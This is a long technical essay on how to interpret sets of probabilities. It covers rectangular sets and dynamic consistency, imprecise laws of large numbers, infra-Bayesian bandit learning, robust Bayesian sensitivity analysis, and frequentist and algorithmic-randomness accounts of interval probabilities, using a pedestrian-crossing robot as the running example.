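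The set of i.i.d. laws is not rectangular. For example, we can paste together a law that uses p = 0.5 for the first observation, then follows the i.i.d. law for 0.3 after a 1 and the one for 0.7 after a 0. Each piece comes from an i.i.d. law in the set, but under the pasted law the first two observations differ with probability 0.70, which is impossible under any i.i.d. law. The set of oblivious laws also fails to be rectangular, for the same reason. Over any finite number of steps, the smallest rectangular set that contains the i.i.d. laws is the full adaptive set. An engineer who starts with a fixed unknown p and then applies the recursion for convenience has unintentionally switched to the step-by-step reading.

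Economists still have a reason to want rectangular sets. Epstein and Schneider show that, for people who judge acts by their worst-case expected value, rectangularity and updating each law separately by Bayes' rule together make choices dynamically consistent. Dynamic consistency requires that if two acts are the same up to now, and a person will prefer the first tomorrow whatever happens today, the person also prefers it today.

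Their own counterexample shows a possible drawback of this. It uses a version of Ellsberg's urn with red, blue and green balls, where red has probability 1/3 and blue has a probability b between 1/6 and 1/2. Somebody draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Before the announcement, a bet on "blue or green" has a winning probability of exactly 2/3, while "red or green" is guaranteed only 1/2, so a cautious person chooses "blue or green". If the announcement is "not green", red has conditional probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which is at least 0.4, while blue's may be as low as 1/3. The person now prefers "red or green". If the announcement is "green", both bets win. The person therefore chooses "blue or green" beforehand but will not prefer it after either announcement.

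Making the set rectangular removes the inconsistency by reversing the initial choice. The enlarged set combines the chance of a green ball under one value of b with the conditional chance of red under another. The probability of red then ranges from 1/5 to 5/9, so the set no longer includes the known fact that it is 1/3. "Blue or green" now has a guaranteed probability of only 4/9, so the person picks "red or green" from the start.

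Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. Epstein and Schneider note that if the first announcement were about red instead of green, the original set would be rectangular and the enlarged one would not. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the word can mislead for this reason. A safety engineer who specifies a rectangular world model therefore also has to specify what becomes known at each step.

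### Frequencies that stay inside the interval

The step-by-step reading still constrains long-run frequencies. By a theorem of Epstein and Schneider, under every law in the adaptive set, with probability one, the frequency of 1s eventually stays within any given positive margin of the interval [0.3, 0.7]. The frequency need not converge, even when the choice of p is oblivious. For example, if p alternates between 0.7 and 0.3, and each stretch is ten times as long as everything before it, the frequency swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

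Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005), in *A strong law of large numbers for capacities*, proved a similar law for another kind of imprecise process, described by capacities, which resemble probabilities but need not add up. The painted urns illustrate why it holds. Each ball drawn has a 30% chance of being black, a 30% chance of being white, and a 40% chance of being left for a painter to colour. By the ordinary law of large numbers, at least 30% of the balls in a long series are black and at least 30% are white, whatever the painter does. In Maccheroni and Marinacci's proof, each observation is likewise a randomly drawn set of possible values, and the choice within the set is left open. They note that in some cases the averages fail to converge with probability one, even in the lower sense. *The law of large numbers for non-additive capacities without continuity* (2026) extends Marinacci's earlier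 version of the law by dropping a technical continuity condition.

These capacity results do not automatically extend to adaptive choice. Epstein and Schneider point out that Marinacci's earlier law does not cover their rectangular set, except in the trivial case where the set contains a single distribution. They therefore needed a separate proof, which uses the backward recursion.

The mathematician Shige Peng developed a further version based on upper expectations, which *General laws of large numbers under sublinear expectations* (2011) restates. Under Peng's definition of i.i.d., the averages converge in law to a "maximal distribution". In the running example, this means that the upper expectation of any bounded continuous function φ of the average tends to the maximum of φ on [0.3, 0.7]. If φ is the distance of the average from 0.5, the limit is 0.2.

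This limit is consistent with both readings. *Sublinear expectation structure under countable state space* (2024) derives the same maximal distribution for a family of fixed laws. The readings differ in how the averages behave along a single sequence. Under each fixed law in that family, the average converges to that law's mean. Under Peng's assumptions, Zhang (2023) shows in *The Limit Points of the Strong Law of Large Numbers* that, with upper probability 1, the averages come arbitrarily close to every point of the interval infinitely often.

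### Learning which set applies

When nature can choose any distribution in a set at each step, data cannot narrow that set, but they can help an agent find out which of several sets applies. Infra-Bayesianism builds on this by making each hypothesis a credal-set model, which describes the environment only in part. One hypothesis is true throughout, as on the fixed-member reading, and nature chooses a distribution from its set at each step.

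Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked this out for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the rules as a game. Before it starts, an adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from a known class and does not reveal it. Each of the T rounds then runs as follows:

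1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from the credal set h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary sees the arm before choosing, and can take the whole history into account, but does not control the draw itself.

An arm's value under hypothesis h is its expected reward under the worst distribution in h(x), and V_h is the value of the best arm. Someone who knew h would choose that arm. This is the maximin rule, or the minimax rule if one counts losses instead of rewards. The learner does not know h*, so its regret over T rounds is

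T × V_h* − (expected total reward).

If the regret grows more slowly than T, then in the long run the learner does at least as well per round as someone who knew the true hypothesis but not nature's choices. The infra-regret is the average of the regret over a prior on hypotheses.

Suppose the robot can use a crossing, where it scores 1 if nobody steps out and 0 otherwise, or a detour that always scores 0.5. On hypothesis A, the probability of a clear crossing lies in [0.3, 0.7], so the detour is better in the worst case. On hypothesis B, it lies in [0.6, 0.9], so the crossing is better. If the crossing is clear with probability 0.65 every day, both hypotheses are true, and the robot can use the crossing and average 0.65, more than the 0.6 it would average in the worst case under B. If the probability later drops to 0.3, the outcomes will be evidence against B, and the robot can return to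 the detour without having predicted the drop.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, state the general result behind this. An algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis earns on average at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. It need not identify the smallest true set. The distance they use between sets is the largest gap from any distribution in the first set to the nearest one in the second, so it depends on the order of the sets. If gaps are measured by the difference in p, the distance from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.3, 0.7] is 0, while the distance in the other direction is 0.1. Any behaviour allowed by [0.4, 0.6] is also allowed by [0.3, 0.7], so it never refutes the wider hypothesis.

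### Why the hypotheses are incomplete

The main motive for infra-Bayesianism is non-realizability, meaning that the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy argue that this is normal for an agent in the physical world, because any family of distributions containing an exact description of the world would be far too large to compute with. A true but incomplete hypothesis is easier to find. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's own movements quite well, but describing the people around it, who may react to its earlier behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, requires a set of distributions.

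Other agents are hard to model even in small games. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns well against every member of the class may itself be outside the class. If Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption is false. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

One could instead make no assumption about the environment and compare the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight, as theorists of adversarial bandits do. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes (where each state and action has a set of transition laws) in which regret measured that way must grow exponentially with episode length. Comparing the learner with the worst-case value avoids this but sets a lower standard. If the crossing is clear with probability 0.7 and hypothesis A is the only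 candidate, a robot that always takes the detour has no regret by this standard, although it loses 0.2 per trip.

Infra-Bayesianism also resolves the urn inconsistency without enlarging the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that keeps the expected value of ruled-out outcomes as an offset. In the urn, after "not green", a law with blue probability b keeps weights of 1/3 for red and b for blue, plus an offset of 2/3 − b for what either bet would have earned on green. "Red or green" is then worth 1 − b, which may be as low as 1/2, and "blue or green" is worth 2/3 for every b. The update preserves both the original preference and the fact that a third of the balls are red, but it requires the agent to remember what it could have won in cases that did not occur.

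### Regret bounds and experiments

Kosoy's 2024 thesis gave an algorithm for a class of problems similar to linear bandits, with regret of order √T. Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z. For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions, T episodes and H steps per episode, they proved a regret bound of H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, compared with an earlier bound of H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on T is 1,000 instead of 10,000, although the new bound grows faster with S. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, and their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

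In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a linear special case in which a polynomial-time learner has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on √T. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, which suggests that it is close to the limit of what can be learned efficiently.

A simpler learner in the same paper has regret of order T^(2/3). It starts with a small set of average outcomes that it considers possible, plays one arm for a whole block of rounds, and averages the outcomes. It enlarges the set only if this average falls outside it. It averages because a single noisy outcome is weak evidence about the distribution that produced it. The learner never discovers options that the adversary does not use, but this does not increase its regret.

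Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems without states. In one of their tests, which is close to the running example, two arms pay 1 or 0. An unknown mechanism picks their success probabilities anew at every step, from [0.3, 0.7] for arm 1 and [0.4, 0.8] for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if arm 1 paid better for a long time, because under the model the probabilities could change as soon as the agent switched.

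An agent that always pulls arm 2 can lose at most 0.3 per step relative to the better arm, while one that always pulls arm 1 can lose 0.5. The classical agents in this test were certain of one corner of the allowed region, and some corners favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The test therefore illustrates that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals do not supply, but it does not show that ordinary Bayesian agents do badly here.

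Their "trap bandit" is more informative. One arm pays off with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent attaches no probability to the world being risky, but uses an ordinary prior for which arm is better. Three of the comparisons, each with agents that choose greedily, give the main picture:

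| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with a good prior when danger is common, and avoids the disaster suffered by a Bayesian with a bad prior. When danger is rare, it gives up most of the available reward. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls.

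The trap bandit, however, provides limited evidence about step-by-step choice. The type of world and the two payoff probabilities are drawn once per run and then stay the same, so the data come from a single fixed member of the set. The test measures the effect of caution about which family of worlds applies.

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts money in one box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box. The environment depends not just on the agent's past actions but on its policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The agent chose the better policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

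### The charge of pessimism

Critics can fairly ask why an engineer should plan for a nature that reacts to everything. To reach 0.70 in the running example, each pedestrian has to respond to the previous one in exactly the way that is worst for the robot, and people crossing a road do not usually coordinate like that. The urn example shows that the recursion can even contradict known facts, and the trap bandit shows that caution can give up a lot of reward when the world is mostly safe.

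Defenders answer that the adversary represents a lack of assumptions. If an engineer can't say how one pedestrian's behaviour depends on the previous one's, they argue, the model should not assume independence. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, call Bayesian learners "implausibly ambitious" about what they can learn in complicated environments. An algorithm with low regret also benefits when nature turns out to be harmless, as the robot did at the crossing, provided that one of its hypotheses guarantees a good result.

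This answer is convincing when the assumption really is missing, but it doesn't justify leaving out something the engineer knows. For example, if the probability p changes only at midnight, the model can include p in its state and let it change only then. Two successive pedestrians on the same day then differ with probability at most 0.50, and the robot is still protected against a different p the next day. If pedestrians cannot see or hear about each other, it may be defensible to assume oblivious choice, which gives a bound of 0.58.

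The step-by-step reading is also less cautious than it is usually thought to be. It requires the probability to stay in [0.3, 0.7] after every possible history, so a single rush hour with a probability of 0.8 violates it, even if the average over the year is 0.5. It also assumes that each step has a precise probability, which some theorists of imprecise probability reject.

A person can compute with a rectangular set without believing that nature chooses anew at each step. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the laws a person considers possible from the set the person uses to evaluate plans. Someone may think that one fixed p governs every step and still use the larger, rectangular set because it makes backward induction work. That person uses the extra laws only to calculate, and would not be surprised by data that looked i.i.d.

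## One precise model with a range of alternatives around it

On the sensitivity reading, an engineer accepts one precise model, at least in principle, and uses the set to see how much the model's conclusions change when uncertain inputs vary. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger (1994) defines in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The main inputs are the data model, which gives the probability of the observations for each value of an unknown such as p, and the prior over those values. An analyst can vary either or both.

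The analyst who estimated that 50 of the urn's hundred balls were black has an i.i.d. base model with p = 0.5, so two successive draws differ with probability 0.50. If p could be off by up to 0.2 in either direction, that probability is between 0.42 and 0.50. The analyst can report that an error of this size lowers the answer by at most 0.08, without claiming that the urn holds between 30 and 70 black balls. The range also depends on what the analyst chose to vary, and letting each draw depend on the one before would have widened it to between 0.30 and 0.70.

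Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes an earlier and stricter statement by Berger that an answer is good only if any reasonable data model and prior would give approximately the same answer. Pericchi (1998) explains in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* that under the sensitivity interpretation, each prior in the set must be reasonable, meaning that somebody could sensibly hold it. Under the rival interpretation, only the upper and lower probabilities of the whole set matter, and the analyst wants "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors".

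### Varying the prior

The imprecise beta model is a simple set of priors for a binary event. A beta prior with mean t and strength s has the same effect as s earlier observations, of which a fraction t were 1s. After n trials with k ones, the posterior mean of p is

(k + st)/(n + s),

which is also the probability that the next observation is a 1. The model fixes s and lets t take any value between 0 and 1, so the posterior mean lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s). Walley (1996) introduced the general version for any number of categories, and Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, suggests s = 1 or s = 2.

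With s = 2 and 310 ones in 1,000 trials, the bounds are 310/1002 and 312/1002, or about 0.309 and 0.311. Before the first trial they were 0 and 1. The final width of 0.002 means only that the choice of prior now hardly matters. Each posterior in the set still has a standard deviation of about 0.015, which leaves p uncertain by about 0.03 either way.

Strictly, a robust Bayesian should object to some of these priors, because when t is close to 0, the prior makes it nearly certain that pedestrians never step out, and nobody believes that. Bernard also describes an earlier version by Walley that restricts t to an interval. If t runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and s = 2, the probability that the first observation is a 1 lies in [0.3, 0.7], as in the running example. After 310 ones in 1,000 trials, the probability that the next observation is a 1 lies in [0.3100, 0.3108].

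After 200 ones in 1,000 trials, the interval is 0.2002 to 0.2010, far below the original 0.3 to 0.7. These data contradict the set on the fixed-member reading but not on this one, where 0.3 and 0.7 were only the lowest and highest guesses that seemed reasonable before the trials.

Finding the ends of a range can be harder than it looks, because the most pessimistic prior may not give the worst case. In one of Lavine's examples, the probability p of observing a 1 is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, with prior probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. After a single 0, the probability that the next observation is a 1 is 0.129. If a 1 represents an accident, moving all the prior weight from p = 0.8 to p = 0.9 makes the prior more pessimistic, but it lowers this probability to 0.122. The observed 0 is less likely under p = 0.9 than under p = 0.8, so Bayes' rule discounts 0.9 more heavily. Lavine gives an algorithm that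 searches for the worst case.

He also computes upper probabilities for priors that need not have a beta shape. If the prior's density may be anywhere from half to twice that of a uniform prior, the upper probability of another 1 is 0.58 after five 1s and five 0s, and 0.56 after ten of each. If the density can differ from the uniform one by up to a factor of ten, the upper probabilities are 0.72 and 0.67.

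### When the prior and the data conflict

The width of the range can depend heavily on the data. Suppose an expert's opinion about a quantity is symmetric around 0, with a 50% chance that the quantity lies between −1 and 1. A normal prior fits this description, and so does a Cauchy prior, which makes extreme values much more likely. The engineer takes one measurement with a standard error of 1. If the measurement is 1, the posterior mean is 0.69 with the normal prior and 0.52 with the Cauchy prior. If it is 10, the posterior means are 6.9 and 9.8. With the Cauchy prior, a surprising measurement largely overrides the expert's opinion. Berger's overview includes such flat-tailed distributions among the procedures that are robust by construction.

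In *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*, Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) show that the inferences they study are effectively robust to the choice of prior when the prior does not conflict with the data, but may not be when it does. A narrow range computed from last year's logs therefore does not guarantee a narrow one this year, because the new data may conflict with the prior.

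*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) describes a more extreme version of the problem. An analyst computes the bounds after seeing the data, and priors in the class that gave those data an arbitrarily small probability can still determine an end of the range. The result may therefore depend on the priors that fit worst. One possible remedy is to drop priors that make the data extremely improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such proposals but says that they need more work to become precise.

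### Varying the data model

The imprecise beta model varies only the prior. Its data model is precise, with a fixed p, independent observations and no recording errors. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, relaxed the last assumption by allowing a small, known probability that a 1 is recorded as a 0 or a 0 as a 1. With s = 2 and two recorded 1s, the probability of another 1 is between 0.5 and 1 if recording is perfect. If there is any chance of error, however small, the range is 0 to 1, and no amount of data narrows it.

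This happens because a prior with t close enough to 0 treats every recorded 1 as an error. In an example with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, the upper probability appears to be about 0.34 on a plot against t, but it climbs to 1 as t goes from 0.99999 to 1. Keeping t between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the problem. This is a good argument for requiring every member of the set to be reasonable on its own.

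A contamination set varies the data model directly. If P₀ is the base model, the set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ,

where Q can be any distribution and ε is the share of cases it may govern. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, apply the same formula to priors, with ε as the amount of error they consider possible in the base prior.

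Suppose the base model gives a probability of harm of 0.001 per encounter, and a share of 0.01 may come from any distribution. In the worst case Q always causes harm, so the upper probability is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.

If Q never causes harm, the probability of harm is 0.00099. About 91% of the upper bound comes from the contamination. Making the robot ten times safer under the base model, with a probability of harm of 0.0001, lowers the upper bound only to 0.0101. With the original base model, ε would have to fall to about 0.001 to lower the upper bound to 0.002. The guarantee therefore depends mostly on ε, which the base model does not determine. The engineer needs other evidence for it, such as how often similar models have missed something important.

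Contaminating a prior changes predictions much less than contaminating the data model by the same share. If the base prior for p is uniform and 1% of it may be replaced by any distribution, the posterior mean after 310 ones in 1,000 trials moves by only about 0.002, and by less as data accumulate. Contaminating 1% of the data model can raise the probability that the next observation is a 1 by about 0.007, and more data do not reduce this.

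Pericchi agrees that imprecision in the data model usually matters more than imprecision in the prior, but leaves it out of his sets because he thinks model selection and hypothesis tests handle it better. Those methods work for faults that show up in the data. But if each encounter independently has a 1% chance of coming from Q, 37% of logs with 100 encounters contain no encounters from Q, so a test on those logs can't detect it.

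### What data can refute

The base model is a precise hypothesis, so data can refute it in the usual way. With a probability of harm of 0.001, the engineer expects about 10 harmful encounters in 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3. Seeing 50 would refute the base model, although the observed rate of 0.005 is within the range from 0.00099 to 0.01099.

Suppose there are 300 instead, a rate of 0.03. If the engineer meant the range to contain the true probability, the range was too narrow. If the engineer meant only that contaminating 1% of the model raises the probability of harm to at most 0.01099, the count does not refute that statement, because the statement is arithmetic.

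Bose's *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* describes the usual criterion for robustness as a small range of posterior expectations over the class. A model can meet this criterion and still fit badly. Suppose the engineer reports that, for every prior mean between 0.3 and 0.7, the next pedestrian steps out with probability 0.31. If all 310 ones came first in the log, every member of the set still gives 0.31, because each assumes a constant p. The report would then be correct about the set but wouldn't help predict whether the next pedestrian steps out.

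The engineer would have found this problem by applying Berger's stricter standard, since a model in which p changes is clearly reasonable after such a log and gives a very different answer. The engineer varied the prior, but the problem was in the data model. Mendoza and Gutierrez Pena (2010) call this kind of stability insensitivity and ask when it is desirable at all. For a safety argument, it is desirable only if the alternatives include the ways the base model is likely to be wrong.

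### Walley's objection

Peter Walley objected that the sensitivity reading presupposes an ideal precise probability, a single distribution that the analyst would settle on with enough time and skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley distinguishes a "correct" but unknown probability from genuine indeterminacy, and argues that when information is scarce, no amount of reasoning will reveal a most probable hypothesis. For example, if the delivery robot is about to enter a town where nobody has ever observed the pedestrians, further reasoning will not narrow [0.3, 0.7] to a precise value such as 0.46.

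Ellsberg's urn shows that the difference can affect behaviour. No single distribution over the marbles justifies people's choices, but one would if they had a precise belief that they could not quite put into words. The encyclopedia credits Katie Steele with observing that a set of probabilities therefore makes these choices rational only if the beliefs themselves are indeterminate or unspecific.

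Robust Bayesians can reply that they assume less than Walley supposes. *Robust Bayes and empirical Bayes analysis with ε-contaminated priors* assumes only that a class of distributions can represent someone's subjective information. If every distribution in the class supports the same decision, it doesn't matter which of them is ideal, or whether any is. The two sides also agree about the mathematics. Pericchi accepts Walley's proof that a person's behaviour can be coherent without arbitrarily fine distinctions between probabilities.

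This reply is convincing as long as the members of the class agree. When they disagree, an analyst can shrink the class by asking the expert further questions, and Berger's overview covers this kind of interactive elicitation. That helps if the expert knows more than the first answers revealed. For the unfamiliar town, more questions would narrow the interval even though the expert had no more knowledge to offer, and Walley's objection seems right in that case.

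### Prices and committees

Walley instead treats lower and upper probabilities as betting rates. If a ticket pays 1 when the next pedestrian steps out, an engineer whose bounds are 0.3 and 0.7 would buy it at any price below 0.3 and sell it at any price above 0.7, but would do neither in between. Someone with a precise probability is always willing to take at least one side of the bet. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a person may also refuse bets out of caution, which would reveal little about their beliefs.

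Philosophers also describe a credal set as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The whole set then contains more information than the intervals. For example, the i.i.d. interval for two 1s in a row, 0.09 to 0.49, overlaps with the interval for a single 1, but every member gives two 1s in a row a lower probability than a single 1.

Prices and committees both describe an agent. If pedestrians step out with probability 0.9, the engineer who sells tickets at 0.7 loses 0.2 per ticket on average, even though the engineer reported the prices truthfully. Coherence rules out only combinations of prices that guarantee a loss, such as buying a ticket at 0.8 and selling the same ticket at 0.7, which costs 0.1 whatever happens. An engineer with coherent prices can still lose money on average for as long as the trading continues.

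The belief reading asserts something about pedestrians only if we also demand accuracy. We could require, for instance, that buying at 0.3 and selling at 0.7 should not lose money in the long run, which means that the frequency of 1s has to stay within the interval. (Calibration of interval forecasts is a related demand.)

Rewarding accuracy is harder for imprecise forecasts. Precise forecasts can be scored with strictly proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score only if they report what they believe. The encyclopedia cites a proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no rule giving a single real number as the score can do this for imprecise forecasts. An engineer whose pay depends on such a score may therefore do at least as well by reporting a different set from the one they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler have proposed a weaker requirement that a scoring rule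 for imprecise forecasts can meet.

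## Whether a precise law lies beneath the set

The fixed-member and step-by-step readings both assume that a precise probability applies each time a pedestrian approaches the robot, even if nobody knows it. Some statisticians and engineers have questioned this. In their view, [0.3, 0.7] can completely describe a source, just as 0.5 completely describes a fair coin. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, call this interpretation "ontic" because it locates the imprecision in the data and not in anyone's knowledge.

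### Frequencies that never settle

Strict frequentists define an event's probability as the limit of its relative frequency in an endless series of trials. If the frequency has no limit, the event has no probability under their definition. The earlier example, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 in ever longer stretches, has no limiting frequency. *Learning Convex Sets of Probability from Data* (Cozman and Chrisman, 1997) uses a milder version with two coins, in which each pair of stretches is twice as long as the pair before. If pedestrians step out with probability 0.3 in the first half of each pair and 0.7 in the second, the overall frequency of 1s keeps moving between about 0.43 in the middle of each pair and 0.50 at the end.

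Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, build a theory for such cases. They start from one infinite sequence of outcomes and assume no probabilities. In place of a limit, they use the limit points of an event's relative frequency, which are the values it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. The smallest limit point is the event's lower probability and the largest is its upper probability. They also prove a converse, that for any closed, convex credal set over finitely many outcomes, some sequence has exactly the lower and upper expectations of that set.

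A set of limit points describes only long-run averages. Suppose every pedestrian steps out until the overall frequency of stepping out reaches 0.7, then nobody does until it falls to 0.3, and the two phases keep alternating. Each phase multiplies the length of the log by 7/3. The limit points fill [0.3, 0.7] exactly, yet anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict almost every outcome. Fröhlich and colleagues have mass decisions in mind, where only the average loss counts. A robot's safety specification usually concerns individual collisions, so an interval of limit points is too weak for it.

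### Unstable averages as a physical claim

Terrence Fine, an engineer at Cornell University, worked on frequentist lower probability with physical systems in mind. The US National Science Foundation funded this work in 1987 because it might help explain flicker noise, a slow fluctuation, in semiconductors and quartz crystal oscillators. Such a device does not seem to change, yet its averages keep changing. Under a single stationary law, whose probabilities stay the same when the starting time shifts, the ergodic theorem implies that averages converge with probability one. So either the law changes or no single law describes the device.

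Fröhlich and colleagues cite experiments collected by Gorban in which frequencies failed to stabilise over very long periods. They also quote Ivanenko and Labkovsky, who expected ordinary probability to break down wherever people act deliberately, which would include pedestrians' behaviour. But they concede that nobody can refute convergence from a finite log, since the frequency may still settle later. The experiments Gorban collected are good evidence against a constant probability, but a precise probability that drifts would also explain them.

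Fine's group also found that unstable frequencies and credal sets are hard to combine. Fröhlich and Williamson recount a 1985 theorem by Kumar and Fine about lower probabilities that are stationary and continuous, and for which at least one ordinary distribution gives every event at least its lower probability. Continuity lets conclusions about longer and longer finite runs carry over to the limit. The theorem shows that any model with all three properties gives a lower probability of 0 to the event that frequencies diverge.

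In 1991 Papamarcou and Fine found stationary models that have a similar continuity property and make divergence certain. No ordinary distribution is compatible with these models, so they have no credal set, and anyone who used them as betting prices could be led into a sure loss. Fröhlich and Williamson keep the credal set and give up continuity. Without continuity, a finite log provides no evidence about the limit points, because any long-run behaviour can follow it.

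### Walley and Fine's estimator

The first theory of this kind came from Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*. Their main model repeats the same lower probability independently at each step. To estimate the lower probability of an event A from n observations, they take the smallest relative frequency over a late stretch of the data:

r̲ₙ(A) = min { rⱼ(A) : k(n) ≤ j ≤ n }.

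Here rⱼ(A) is the frequency of A after j observations, and the starting point k(n) grows without bound as n does. Starting late avoids the large swings of small samples. For the pedestrians whose probability alternates in ever longer stretches, with n = 1,000,000 and k(n) = 1,000, the minimum is close to 0.43 and the maximum is close to 0.50.

According to Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, the estimator's lower probability of failure divided by its lower probability of success tends to 0 as n grows. An estimate succeeds if it is within some margin δ of the true lower probability.

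Walley and Fine's result is much weaker than it sounds. They show only that the lower probability of failure shrinks faster than the lower probability of success, and both tend to 0. Suppose the model is [0.3, 0.7] and the estimate succeeds if it is close to 0.3. The lower probability of success tends to 0 because the model allows a constant probability of 0.5, which would bring the estimate close to 0.5. The lower probability of failure tends to 0 because the model also allows a constant probability of 0.3, which makes failure unlikely.

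Even when the estimator finds the limit points, they may not include the probabilities that applied at individual steps. In the log with alternating stretches, the limit points run from 0.43 to 0.50, but each pedestrian stepped out with probability 0.3 or 0.7. Whenever the probability is 0.7, a bettor who knows the pattern can buy a ticket at a price of 0.50 that pays 1 if the pedestrian steps out, for an average gain of 0.20 per ticket.

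Fine's later work with Fierens and Rêgo, including *A Frequentist Understanding of Sets of Measures* (2009), therefore looks at frequencies along subsequences. A selection rule, such as "every encounter at night", picks which steps to count. Their model also lets each probability depend on earlier outcomes, as happens with adaptive choice. For the simpler case of probabilities fixed in advance, Fröhlich and Williamson prove that frequencies along any rule based on the step number end up within the convex hull of the set. If the probabilities come arbitrarily close to some value infinitely often, the frequency along some rule converges to that value. But that rule may be impossible to carry out, because there may be no algorithm that computes which steps it selects.

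### Randomness for an interval

The theory of algorithmic randomness makes this limitation precise. *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise* (de Cooman and De Bock, 2021) uses a betting game to test a sequence against an interval.

A Forecaster announces [0.3, 0.7], and a Sceptic bets against it. The interval sets betting rates, as it did for Walley, so before each encounter Sceptic may buy tickets on a 1 for 0.70 each or sell them for 0.30 each. She starts with a capital of 1 and may never borrow. No bet has a positive expected gain under any p in the interval, so her capital is a test supermartingale.

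A sequence is random for [0.3, 0.7] if no implementable strategy makes Sceptic's capital grow without bound on it. A strategy is implementable, roughly, if an algorithm can compute its bets from the past outcomes. Without this restriction, no sequence would be random, because for every sequence there is a strategy that already lists its outcomes and makes the capital grow without bound. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2022) considers four versions of the definition, which differ in how an algorithm must compute the strategy and how fast the capital must grow. The paper's results hold for all four.

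The predictable sequence, in which everyone steps out for a long stretch and then nobody does, fails this test. Sceptic can stake half her capital each time on the last outcome repeating. At a price of 0.70, a correct bet multiplies her capital by about 1.21 and a wrong one halves it. She is wrong only once per stretch, and the stretches keep getting longer, so she becomes arbitrarily rich. The only interval for which this sequence is random is [0, 1]. With that interval, a ticket costs 1 to buy and sells for 0, so no strategy can make a profit.

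A sequence that is random for a constant forecast of 0.5 is also random for the interval [0.3, 0.7], because a wider interval permits fewer bets. The same holds for a sequence that is random for a forecast of 0.3 by day and 0.7 at night. De Cooman and De Bock point out that the interval is then a simpler but less precise model than the changing forecast.

### A precise forecast with the same random sequences

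Persiau and colleagues prove that for every interval [p, q] with p < q, there is a precise forecast that always stays within the interval and has exactly the same random sequences. For [0.3, 0.7], the argument runs as follows:

1. Take a sequence of 0s and 1s to act as a switch. It must be so irregular that no rule from a certain countable family picks out infinitely many steps at which the switch is always 0, or always 1.
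2. Forecast 0.3 when the switch is 0 and 0.7 when it is 1.
3. This forecast permits every bet that the interval permits, and some extra ones. When the forecast is 0.7, for example, Sceptic may also sell tickets at 0.70. An implementable strategy that made such extra bets infinitely often would pick out infinitely many steps at which the switch has the same value, which the first step rules out.
4. From some point on, therefore, every implementable strategy makes only bets that the interval permits too. If it gets arbitrarily rich against the precise forecast, a rescaled version of it does so against the interval.

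The precise forecast has to change over time, and no algorithm can compute it. Sceptic also has to bet without seeing it, because her strategy receives only past outcomes.

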